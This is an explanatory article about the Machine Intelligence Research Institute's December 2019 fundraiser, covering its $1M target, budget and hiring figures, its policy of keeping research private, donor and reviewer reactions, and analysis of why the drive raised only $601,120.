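# MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser, and why the next one came only in 2025

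## What did MIRI ask for in December 2019, and what was the money for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and focuses on future systems more capable than humans. In December 2019 MIRI asked the public for $1M. Donors gave $601,120, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* says that the institute ran no other fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

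Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Their stated purpose was to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI. The group took its present name in 2013, and by 2019 it said it wanted to understand how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals. Nate Soares had been executive director since 2015. Yudkowsky sat on the board and did research. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, drew up the budgets and wrote the fundraising appeal. MIRI then had about 30 staff.

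MIRI had long raised money through public drives. Over the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. MIRI ran two drives in 2015, and *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reports that 263 donors gave $631,957 in the summer one. From 2016 it ran one a year. The 2016 drive raised $589,248, the 2017 drive about $2.5M during a boom in cryptocurrency prices, and the 2018 drive $951,817 from 348 donors, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The $1M MIRI asked for in 2019 was close to the 2018 total.

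The drive ran from 2 to 31 December. In the launch post, MIRI (2019) set a single target of $1M, whereas in earlier drives it had set several and told donors what each further sum would buy. In December 2017, for example, MIRI (2017) explained that $625,000 would let it carry out its growth plans for one year and $850,000 for two, while $1.25M would let it hire about twice as fast. Bourgon gave no such list for the $1M, and he named no hire or workshop that depended on reaching it.

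### How MIRI arrived at $1M

Bourgon expected MIRI to spend between $6.4M and $7.4M in 2020, with a point estimate of $6.8M, up from about $6M in 2019. With another $1M, MIRI would enter 2020 with enough money in hand or pledged to cover 1.25 to 1.5 years of planned spending. He called this level of reserves (also called runway) "exactly where we want to be". It would support further hiring and give MIRI the confidence to commit to salaries.

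He did not publish the balance, but it can be estimated. At $6.8M a year, 1.25 to 1.5 years of spending comes to $8.5M to $10.2M. Subtracting the $1M target leaves $7.5M to $9.2M that MIRI already had or expected, enough for 1.1 to 1.35 years. The target would cover a little under eight weeks of spending, but the range Bourgon gave for reserves was three months wide, so a donor could not have told from these figures whether MIRI would reach its preferred level without the fundraiser.

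Tax filings allow a rough outside check on Bourgon's range. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the charity's yearly returns, lists net assets of $8.62M at the end of 2019. That is 1.27 years of a $6.8M budget, near the bottom of the range. Net assets differ from reserves because they can include items that can't be spent on salaries, such as the value of a renovated office, but the filing gives no reason to doubt the general size of the reserves.

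Part of the cushion was money that had not yet arrived. A reader asked under the launch post whether MIRI knew of large, likely grants that did not appear on the progress bar. MIRI replied that its reserves estimate already included every grant it knew it would receive or thought very likely. It left out any grant whose arrival, size or structure was uncertain. At least two grants passed that test:

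- MIRI (2019) had announced in April that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and since renamed Coefficient Giving, would give at least about $1.06M in 2020.
- MIRI also expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had supported it before. The grant turned out to be $300,000, and MIRI (2020) told its readers the following April to lower the reserves estimate by the difference.

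The BERI shortfall alone was nearly a third of the target. If Bourgon had known about it in December, he would have asked for about $1.3M by the same reasoning.

The year before, he had used a different rule. MIRI (2018) tried to raise enough in each calendar year to pay for the next:

*target = next year's budget − money already raised this year*

By 25 November 2018 MIRI had raised about $4.3M. Bourgon's point estimate for 2019 spending was $4.8M, so the first target was $500,000. The top of his range was $5.5M, so the second was $1.2M. Both budgets left out one-time costs such as moving office, so that donors would see what MIRI cost in a normal year. He also considered a $100,000 target, enough to reach the bottom of his range at $4.4M, but dropped it as misleading. The targets did not take reserves into account, though he mentioned that MIRI had about 1.5 years of them.

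The 2018 formula would have produced a much larger target for 2019, about $2.9M, which is more than any MIRI drive had raised. The tax filing for 2019 lists $4.55M in contributions. Subtracting the $601,120 from the drive leaves roughly $3.9M raised beforehand, against a budget of $6.8M. The estimate is rough because the filings and MIRI's own tallies do not match closely. For 2018, the filing lists $5.5M in contributions, while MIRI counted a little over $5.1M.

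Bourgon did not explain the switch, which was partly a return to older practice. MIRI had based its 2017 targets on how fast it could grow while keeping 1.5 years of reserves, and before that it had aimed for one year. A charity that meets its target under the 2018 rule never has to draw on savings to pay for the next year, whereas the 2019 rule lets it draw down savings as long as enough is left. MIRI was drawing down its savings, since its filing for 2019 lists expenses of $6.05M against revenue of $4.76M. Donors could not have seen the size of that gap from the $1M target alone.

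### Ten more researchers

Most of MIRI's budget went on salaries, and most of the budget's growth came from hiring researchers. In 2016 MIRI employed seven technical researchers on a budget of about $1.75M, and planned to level off at 13 to 17 researchers, costing $3M to $4M a year (MIRI 2016). It dropped that ceiling in 2017, when it began a new, mostly private research programme that required software as well as mathematics. Good engineers are easier to find than people who can invent a research direction alone, and MIRI now believed it could use many more engineers. It aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers.

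Hiring started slowly, and MIRI had made two of the ten hires by November 2018. In its review of that year, MIRI counted three and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. It made eight, and a ninth person was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20 (including one person on a six-month trial). The recruits included Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote a well-known 2019 paper on how trained AI systems can come to pursue goals of their own, and Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Bourgon proposed keeping the same pace and adding around ten more people by the end of 2021.

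MIRI found most of its candidates through workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California, with free lodging, food and travel for participants. The organisers drew participants largely from communities whose ways of thinking they considered well suited to the problems, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics. About half the curriculum was CFAR's kind of material, and the other half was about alignment. MIRI and CFAR held eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, and MIRI planned ten for 2020.

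CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) reports that MIRI had hired six graduates of the workshops. Across all organisations, 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR judged that the workshops had played a real part in nine of those cases. These are the organisers' own judgements about what people would otherwise have done, and CFAR admitted that it found such questions hard. But six hires is a large number compared with a two-year total of eight or nine, so it is understandable that MIRI wanted more workshops. The pandemic ended the series early in 2020.

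Growth cost more than MIRI forecast. The table sets its published forecasts beside the expenses in its tax filings.

| Year | First forecast | Later forecast | Expenses in tax filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M (December 2017) | about $3.5M (November 2018) | $3.66M |
| 2019 | $3.5M (December 2017) | $4.8M, range $4.4M–$5.5M (November 2018) | $6.05M |
| 2020 | $6.8M, range $6.4M–$7.4M (December 2019) | slightly above $7.4M (December 2020) | $7.72M |

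In a footnote to the launch post, Bourgon acknowledged that 2019 spending, at about $6M, had exceeded the range he published a year earlier, but wrote that it matched the higher end of estimates MIRI had revised internally in early 2019. Donors had not seen the revised estimates. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) attributed most of the 2020 overrun to relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19, which MIRI could not have budgeted for in December 2019.

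The 2018 overrun had a different cause. Donors had given far more than MIRI expected in the 2017 drive, and MIRI found uses for the money: about $300,000 to secure and fit out a larger office, about $170,000 on interns, more workshops, and raises for staff who had been earning well below market rates. Bourgon had noted in 2018 that MIRI would probably spend more if it raised more. This makes it harder to base a fundraising target on a budget, because the budget depends partly on how much donors have given. The promise of 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves also depended on the budget. At MIRI's actual 2020 spending, the same reserves would have lasted 1.1 to 1.3 years.

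### Was MIRI expensive?

That winter a reviewer of AI safety charities published MIRI's figures on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to give where their money will do the most good. One reader was surprised by the jump in spending from $3.75M in 2018 to $6M in 2019, and added that $6M for 18 staff, about $333,000 per person, seemed high.

Bourgon answered that MIRI had 30 staff, which lowers the figure to $200,000. He said most of the increase since 2017 came from the staff doubling, with more new people joining in 2019 than in 2018.

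The reader then tried again with the 2020 budget. It had $3.56M for research personnel, $1.4M for general personnel and $0.51M for researchers MIRI had yet to hire. Divided among 30 people, that made about $182,000 each. Bourgon replied that this was still too high. The $0.51M was for people who were not among the 30, the general personnel line allowed for one more operations hire, and the research line also paid interns and contractors. The reader took out the $0.51M, subtracted a guess of $0.56M for interns and contractors, and counted the extra operations hire:

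*($3.0M + $1.4M) / 31 ≈ $142,000*

Bourgon agreed that this was a reasonably good estimate. It covers salaries and related costs such as benefits, so take-home pay was lower. The reader had also asked about the $0.8M for the "cost of doing business", and learned that just over half of it was rent.

In his replies, Bourgon assumed that new staff would arrive evenly through the year, so each would cost, on average, half a year's pay in the year of hiring. The $0.51M for new researchers in 2020 would therefore become about $1M in 2021, even if MIRI hired no one else. Hiring in 2020 would thus commit MIRI to higher spending in 2021, which is a fair reason to want more than twelve months of money in hand.

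Pay varied widely around the average. The 2019 filing on ProPublica lists $428,513 for Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer who had joined the year before, $147,697 for Yudkowsky, $128,290 for Soares and $98,138 for Bourgon. MIRI had announced in 2017 that it would generally pay excellent research applicants whatever they needed to join, while some of its existing staff had asked for low salaries to keep costs down. At $142,000 per person, the $1M that MIRI wanted from the public would have covered seven salaries for a year. It would have covered between four and five people after adding each person's share of the rent, workshops and other expenses in the $6.8M budget.

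## What was MIRI keeping private, and how did donors respond?

MIRI wanted most of its new engineers for the research programme it had begun in 2017 (the 2017-initiated research), and it kept the technical details of that programme to itself. Its fullest public account is a long post from November 2018. Several staff members wrote it together, and it carries the byline Nate (2018) because Soares endorsed all of it and supplied many of the ideas. He named three themes:

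- MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a huge set of internal numbers in small steps, each meant to make the system's errors a little smaller. Nobody designs the system that comes out, so it is hard to tell what goals it has. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly but that people could understand and align from the start. It did not expect to match gradient descent for speed or ease of use.
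- MIRI was trying to find parts of thinking that people could inspect *as* thinking, without going back to the older style of AI built from hand-written symbolic rules.
- MIRI was running software experiments on alignment problems that were deeper than any that researchers had simulated before.

Soares traced the work to his own ideas and those of Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had started a precursor to it about three years earlier.

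The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about types, the kinds of thing an expression can stand for. A Haskell compiler rejects a program that tries to add a number to a sentence. Researchers often used type theory, the mathematics behind such rules, to think about their code. This gave them quick feedback on whether the code passed the type check, but a program can pass and still have no bearing on alignment.

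Soares also wrote that, as a rule of thumb, anyone who wasn't excited by MIRI's earlier theories, such as logical induction, probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Both the old work and the new aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which Soares described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides:

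*8 + ∞ = ∞, so 8 = 0*

The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. Soares had got past this confusion by the age of twenty, though he didn't think he was as good a mathematician as they were. He had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. In Cantor's theory, two infinite collections are the same size if you can pair off their members, and subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, so the step to 8 = 0 is not allowed.

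Soares thought that ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI system were still in their 1700 state. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reasons about the board and not the world, which is one reason nobody fears that it will take over. But Soares could not say precisely what it means for a system to reason about the real world. It can't require a correct physical theory, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world without one. He took the lack of a precise answer as a sign that researchers could not yet state the alignment problem precisely.

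He admitted that most outsiders would see no practical use in the research, and that for now people would have to judge it mainly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. Donors would have found the research hard to assess even if MIRI had published all of it.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because doing so would have a specific safety benefit.

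MIRI was in a hurry because it considered general-purpose AI a likely cause of catastrophe and did not know how long it had. It wanted its researchers to spend their time on research rather than on explaining it. Nate Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Similarly, engineers who build AI systems had no use for logical induction. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

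He wrote most about the worry that alignment research might speed up AI in general, which he explained with two examples from mathematics. Computers round off numbers, and interval arithmetic keeps track of the error by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. The square root of a number between 4 and 9, for example, lies between 2 and 3. The method makes calculations safer but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI ought to spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turned out like interval arithmetic, but publishing one that turned out like probability theory might bring dangerous systems closer.

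Soares found both outcomes plausible and thought that researchers could rarely tell in advance which would happen. This is slightly at odds with his claim that outsiders would get nothing from the work, because publishing an idea that AI engineers can't use won't help them build anything, at least for now. He answered that the consequences of an insight may take five or ten years to appear.

The worry also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. They, Soares included, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. On retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer. Secrecy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the researchers' own impressions, and Soares did not compare what they produced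 in open and closed settings.

MIRI would have had almost the same reasons for secrecy whether its research was close to success or making no progress, so donors could learn very little from the policy about how the research was going.

Soares listed the drawbacks of keeping research private. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. Outside researchers could not build on its insights as they appeared, and would give MIRI less feedback. Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction. MIRI would also struggle to raise money, because it would be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting". MIRI planned to make up for some of the harm to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected the other drawbacks, including the harm to fundraising, to affect MIRI more or less in full.

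These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. Soares, writing less than a year after the record 2017 drive, said that outreach no longer seemed to be MIRI's strength and that money had become less of a constraint. By December 2019 MIRI was planning to spend nearly twice what it had spent in 2018, so it depended more on donors than it had when it decided to share less with them.

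### What a donor could inspect in December 2019

MIRI still published some of its work, and its launch post for the drive pointed to several examples. One was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper Hubinger co-wrote. Another, *Thoughts on Human Models*, argues that researchers should prioritize approaches that don't require an AI system to model people. A third, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, is a decision theory paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most respected journals, had accepted.

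Bourgon introduced these as snapshots "without any intended implication that this is representative of the whole". They were good evidence that MIRI employed or funded capable people, but weak evidence about the research MIRI started in 2017. The Damascus paper dated from 2017. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, wrote another of the papers, on how a learning system can avoid irreversible mistakes with a little human help. Kosoy has said that she receives money from MIRI but is not an employee and is "not privy to its internal operation or secrets", so donors could learn little from her papers about what was happening inside MIRI.

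Donors could also put questions to a MIRI researcher. In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, who split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach, took questions from the public on an online forum. He warned in advance that his technical work was mostly private and that there were many questions about it he couldn't answer.

Soares gave donors a few paragraphs on the private programme in the launch post. He reported that progress in 2019 had been "slower than expected" but steady, and that he felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would stare for hours at something blocking them, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they found that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into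 repairing his own frameworks, and he had expected exciting results sooner, but he still expected them "reasonably soon".

This was a frank thing to write in an appeal for $1M, but it is much stronger evidence of Soares's honesty than of progress in the research. People can feel less confused because they understand something better, or because they have got used to a mistaken way of looking at it. By Soares's own account, real deconfusion can pass from one person to another, as it did when he learned about infinity. If MIRI had published its new concepts, outsiders could have checked whether they too could now think more clearly, but the policy prevented nearly everyone outside the institute from doing this. Soares's forecast proved too hopeful, and in 2020 MIRI concluded that the programme had largely failed.

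### A regular donor declines to give

The argument about salaries began with a post by a reviewer of AI safety charities who had given to MIRI for many years. The review had some reach among donors. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with effective altruists, listed it alongside the well-known charity evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators.

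The reviewer took the case for secrecy seriously. Some ideas in alignment might be dangerous to spread, and researchers who have to publish might sensibly avoid those ideas altogether. If preventing a catastrophe requires secret research, it was not clear that anyone was much better suited to do it than MIRI. A year earlier, the reviewer had also pointed out that donors who refuse to fund secret work give charities a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas.

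But donors who fund secret work on trust are easy to exploit. A research group might publish nothing because it has found nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or, at worst, because they are doing something wrong and hope to avoid getting caught. The reviewer thought that MIRI's researchers were intelligent and that they probably believed their work was important, but added that talented groups have spent years in isolation on things that turned out not to matter.

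The reviewer also put little weight on Soares's account of a slow year, because charities differ so much in how optimistic or salesy they are that their self-reports are of little use for comparing them. That is a fair reason to discount boasting, but it applies less well to a charity that admits to being behind while asking for money.

Two academic philosophers had recently criticised MIRI's work on decision theory. The reviewer thought most of their criticisms were mistaken, but was persuaded that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. The reviewer suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophy. Keeping a field's best results private may also make it look unproductive to people considering joining it.

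Donors might responsibly fund secret research if they understood and completely trusted the researchers' moral code, but the reviewer did not think MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. In the 2018 edition of the review, the reviewer had suggested that a few large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to others. If MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told the reviewer.

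The reviewer put the verdict at the end of the review in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions before decoding it. In it, the reviewer praised MIRI's past work as groundbreaking and hard to replace, but said they could not in good faith give that year because of the lack of disclosure. They added that MIRI's budget was already quite large.

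Secrecy seems to have mattered more than MIRI's finances. The reviewer estimated that MIRI had $9.35M in cash and pledges, or about 1.4 years of its 2020 budget. This would have put MIRI inside its preferred range before the drive raised anything, although the estimate may include pledges that Bourgon left out of his own figure. The reviewer planned to give to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, even though it had about 2.2 years of funding by the same method. The center was much smaller, with a budget of about $2.15M, but it also published a great deal.

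The reviewer had made the same decision in almost the same words in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced the policy. So MIRI had lost this donor before the 2019 drive began. The 2018 drive still raised nearly $1M.

### Could donors judge work they could not see?

The review also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, where several readers defended MIRI. A researcher who received funding from MIRI agreed that donors could fairly judge a charity by its public output alone, but saw no reason to rule one out for also having private output. The researcher argued that some of a donor's money goes to things with no visible benefit, much as some of it goes to management.

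On this view, a donor can assess MIRI without trusting it by counting only the public work and valuing the rest at zero. MIRI does poorly by that standard. It spent about $6M in 2019, three times as much as the Berkeley centre, and its leaders had assigned much of its effort to work that would not be published. To prefer MIRI, a donor would have to think its public papers were worth several times as much per page as the centre's, or give some credit to the private research, which would again require trusting MIRI.

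In a longer reply, a reader who had supported giving to MIRI for years denied that publication had ever provided much of a check. The reader said that few academics or companies had taken an interest in MIRI's work while it was open. The handful of independent-minded researchers who had engaged with it mostly said they couldn't see why it would succeed, which is different from showing that it would fail. The reader had always relied on a judgement about how clearly MIRI's leaders reasoned. Those leaders had recognised the danger from AI early, and *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of posts on how to reason about agents that are part of the world they act in, had finally made the purpose of their technical work clear.

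The same reader doubted that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results, because it had been cautious about releasing results when it did have them. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. Soares had also reported solving the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI system could justifiably trust a successor at least as capable as itself. He had not published the solution, but the reader was sure he was telling the truth.

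These are good reasons to think that MIRI was sincere, and they count against the reviewer's darkest explanation. They are weaker evidence that the research was good, since sincere people can spend years on a mistaken idea. MIRI's caution over logical induction shows that it took secrecy seriously before 2018, but it eventually released that result and outsiders could read the proofs, while for tiling agents they had only Soares's word.

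Another commenter challenged the claim that nobody had been checking, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had commissioned an evaluation of MIRI's work and had made a substantial grant because it was impressed by the logical induction paper. MIRI's defender confirmed this and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought the work was pretty terrible until that paper appeared. A third commenter linked to an assessment by the person who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI research, who had put the chance that MIRI's older, public research agenda would be very helpful at around 10%.

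The defender conceded the point and hoped MIRI would write up at least a few clear results over the following years. The same reader added that it would have been hard to plan around MIRI without Soares's yearly progress report, because outsiders might have learned only after several years that its researchers had come to think the work was doomed.

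## How much did the drive raise, and why did it fall short?

The drive raised $601,120 from at least 259 donors, or 60% of the $1M target. Two weeks after it closed, MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave a total of a little over $526,000 from about 240 donors. That total left out matching because Facebook had not yet announced how much it would add to gifts made through its site. Facebook's share was $45,915, and MIRI confirmed in its next newsletter that the $601,120 included matching. Most of the remaining $29,000 or so probably came from gifts made in December but processed in January, since the number of donors also rose by about twenty.

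### Giving Tuesday

Giving Tuesday is a day of charity appeals held on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving. In 2019 it fell on 3 December, the second day of the drive. Facebook offered to match gifts dollar for dollar until it had given away $7M, with a limit of $100,000 per charity and $20,000 per donor. The offer opened at 5 a.m. Pacific time. The year before, $7M in matching money had run out in 16 seconds.

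In *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019), MIRI told its supporters to test their credit cards with a small gift, synchronise their clocks and donate at exactly 5:00:00. It hoped to reach the $100,000 limit. Facebook normally capped gifts at $2,499, so MIRI passed on instructions for raising the cap, which would let a supporter make two gifts of $9,999.

According to EA Giving Tuesday, a group that helped effective altruists take part, Facebook brought back the lower cap about half an hour before the start. Anyone hoping to give close to $20,000 now needed eight gifts instead of two. Facebook's payment system also slowed once the match began, so some people who clicked within the first few seconds still missed the $7M, which ran out during the fourteenth second.

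Supporters gave MIRI $77,325 that day, and Facebook matched $45,915 of it, less than half of what MIRI had hoped for. Even so, Facebook matched 59% of donations to MIRI, compared with 52% for all the charities in the group's campaign.

MIRI wrote in its review of the drive that 20% of the total came in during a single minute, which is about right. According to the January newsletter, $67,484 in gifts arrived in the first 20 seconds. With the match, that is 18.9% of the $601,120 total. The whole day's gifts of $77,325 and the match add up to $123,240, or 20.5%.

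### The last three drives compared

The 2017 figures below come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). For 2018, the table uses the totals MIRI posted when the drive closed. MIRI later revised them up slightly, to $951,817 from 348 donors, and the calculations further down use the revised total.

| Drive | Total raised | Donors | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $6,996 |
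| 2018 | $946,981 | 345 | $2,745 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | at least 259 | at most $2,321 |

MIRI counted 259 donors in 2019, a quarter fewer than in 2018, but the two counts are hard to compare because many more people gave anonymously in 2019 and MIRI counted all of them as one donor. The true number of donors was higher than 259, and the true average per donor was lower than $2,321. MIRI thought the rise in anonymous giving might be due to new privacy laws.

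The 2018 donor count may also have been unusually high. That year MIRI took part in WeTrust Spring, a campaign that matched gifts of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. WeTrust based its matching partly on how many people gave to each charity, so a gift of 0.1 ether, worth about $12, could bring in several times its value. MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts, more than any other charity in the campaign. If most came from different people, they could explain much of the apparent loss of about 90 donors.

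### The missing matching money

In its review, MIRI listed eight possible reasons for the poor result and said it did not know how much each had mattered. One was that it had taken part in only one counterfactual matching campaign in 2019, down from three in 2018. Such campaigns bring a charity money it would not otherwise have received.

The drop in outside matching is the easiest reason to measure, and it accounts for most of the fall from 2018. Matching brought in $352,000 that year, about 37% of the total. Donors' employers supplied about $62,000 of this, and outside sponsors supplied the other $290,000. Of the sponsors' money, $229,000 came from the Double Up Drive, a campaign in which professional poker players and their friends matched gifts to a list of charities. In 2019 the only outside match MIRI reported was $46,000 from Facebook.

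*Fall in outside matching: $290,000 − $46,000 = $244,000*

*Fall in the whole drive: $952,000 − $601,000 = $351,000*

The loss of outside matching accounted for about 70% of the fall in the drive's total. Money from donors and their employers fell 16%, from roughly $662,000 to $555,000, while the total fell 37%.

Given these figures, the $1M target also looks more ambitious than it did beside the 2018 total. Facebook could add no more than $100,000, so MIRI would have needed at least $900,000 from donors and their employers, over a third more than they gave in 2018.

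MIRI suggested that some of its supporters may have felt less drawn to give because fewer matches were available. This effect was probably much smaller than the direct loss. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity that helped run the 2018 Double Up Drive, estimated what share of donors' own gifts the match had prompted. For people who had given at least $10,000, it looked at their past giving and asked the donors and the charities. Where it learned nothing, it assumed 10%. The average was 15%, which it also applied to smaller donors. If the same share held for MIRI, the match would have drawn about $34,000 in extra gifts. But the estimate covers every charity in the campaign and is partly based on guesses.

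The Double Up Drive ran again in December 2019 with $1.5M in matching funds, according to *EA Organization Updates November 2019* (2019). MIRI seems not to have been one of the drive's charities, and MIRI's review did not explain why. In 2018 MIRI had owed its place largely to two poker players, Aaron Merchak and Martin Crowley, whom it thanked by name. Sponsors can have the same doubts as anyone else about a charity's secrecy or growing budget, so the figures show where the shortfall arose but not necessarily why.

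### Few large gifts

MIRI also pointed out that one to four large donors strongly affect each drive, and many of them give only once or occasionally. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts were above $50,000.

In 2017, by contrast, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $763,970, and the bitcoin investor Christian Calderon gave $367,575. Together they made up 45% of the drive. In 2019, one more gift the size of Calderon's would have brought MIRI within about $31,000 of its target. A charity that depends this much on a few donors can have a poor fundraiser without a general loss of support.

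It is harder to tell whether luck explains the fall from 2018, because MIRI did not list the biggest gifts to the 2018 drive. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) mentions a $1.02M gift from an anonymous Ethereum investor, but that whole drive raised less, so the gift must have arrived at another time of year.

### Ether prices and tax law

Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. The price had fallen a long way since the 2017 drive. According to the monthly table in *Ethereum price*, one ether cost:

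- $467 on 1 December 2017 and $773 a month later
- $119 on 1 December 2018 and $141 a month later
- $151 on 1 December 2019 and $131 a month later.

Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the 2017 drive, or about $1.65M, and about 6% of the 2018 drive, or $57,000. Cryptocurrency donations fell by $1.6M, slightly more than the drive's total did, so other donations rose a little.

Ether prices can't explain much of the fall from the 2018 drive to the 2019 drive, because ether was generally worth more during the second. The Next Web's *Shorting Ethereum before Q4 2019 would've been a good idea* (2020) describes a long spell below $100 in December 2018, whereas the price in December 2019 mostly stayed above $120. Anyone waiting for a return to 2017 prices had at least as much reason to wait in 2018. Even if every cryptocurrency donor from the 2018 drive had stayed away in 2019, MIRI would have lost only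 $57,000. MIRI compared the 2019 price only with the 2017 price, and lower prices can help explain the fall from 2017. Donors may have been sincere about waiting for higher prices, since MIRI received very large gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021, when prices were far higher.

The tax explanation has a similar problem with dates, because the tax change took effect in 2018, the year before the drive. American taxpayers can subtract from their taxable income either a fixed sum, called the standard deduction, or an itemised list of expenses that includes gifts to charity. Andreoni and Durnford (2019) explain in *Effects of the TCJA on Itemization Status and Charitable Deduction* that a new law nearly doubled the standard deduction for married couples, from $12,700 in 2017 to $24,000 in 2018. In 2017, a couple with $10,000 of other itemised deductions who gave $5,000 to MIRI would have been better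 off itemising, because their $15,000 total exceeded the standard deduction. In 2018 the standard deduction was larger than that total, so the same gift would have saved them no tax.

That was already true during the 2018 drive, but some donors may have reacted late. *How the tax overhaul contributed to a drop in charitable giving* (Eisenberg, 2019) quotes Eric Toder of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, who expected some people to notice the change only when they filled in their 2018 returns, and so to give differently in 2019. Other donors may have combined two years' gifts into one to get above the new threshold, and those who chose 2018 would have skipped 2019. MIRI had noticed supporters changing the timing of their gifts, and suggested it might run future drives across the new year so that donors could choose which tax year to use.

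National figures give this explanation little support. Individual giving fell 1.1% in 2018, the first year of the new rules, but rose 4.7% in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *American Charitable Donations Highest on Record for Past 3 Years* (2020). Toder also noted that most of the richest donors still itemised, so the law gave them little reason to hold back the large gifts that MIRI was missing.

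### Secrecy, growth and changing habits

Secrecy does not seem to have put donors off at once. MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy four days before the 2018 drive began, and that drive still beat its first target by a wide margin. MIRI had been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017, as it acknowledged in *2017 in review* (2018), so even the record drive came after the practice had begun.

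But donors may have needed time to feel the policy's effects. In December 2018 they had only just read MIRI's long defence of it. By December 2019 they had lived with it for a year and seen some discouraging scores. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's more mathematical research, had predicted how much progress its published work would make in five areas during 2018, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). In May 2019 he scored three of the areas below his prediction. One of them, how an AI system can model a world that it is part of, got a 1 instead of the 3 he had predicted. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, and MIRI warned that the scores did not measure its progress as a whole. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would publish, so donors lost one of their few ways to judge its progress.

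Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with its secrecy policy or could no longer judge its work, and MIRI also cited the reviewer who had declined to give for the same reason. This is better evidence than MIRI had for most of its other explanations. It shows that secrecy cost MIRI some money, but MIRI did not publish how much these people had given before.

Donors may also have felt that a bigger MIRI needed them less. Its planned budget rose from $4.8M at the time of the 2018 drive to $6.8M a year later, so this concern could well have grown. MIRI had argued in 2017 that extra money would stay about as useful as the organization grew, because it could keep hiring good people. Donors who doubted this had more reason to give elsewhere in 2019. MIRI's reserves are a less likely cause, since it had already told donors in 2018 that it held about 1.5 years' worth.

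MIRI also suggested that some donors had stopped earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary) and had moved into jobs working directly on the problems they cared about. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a large following among effective altruists, had been changing its advice on earning to give. MIRI did not say how many of its donors had made this move.

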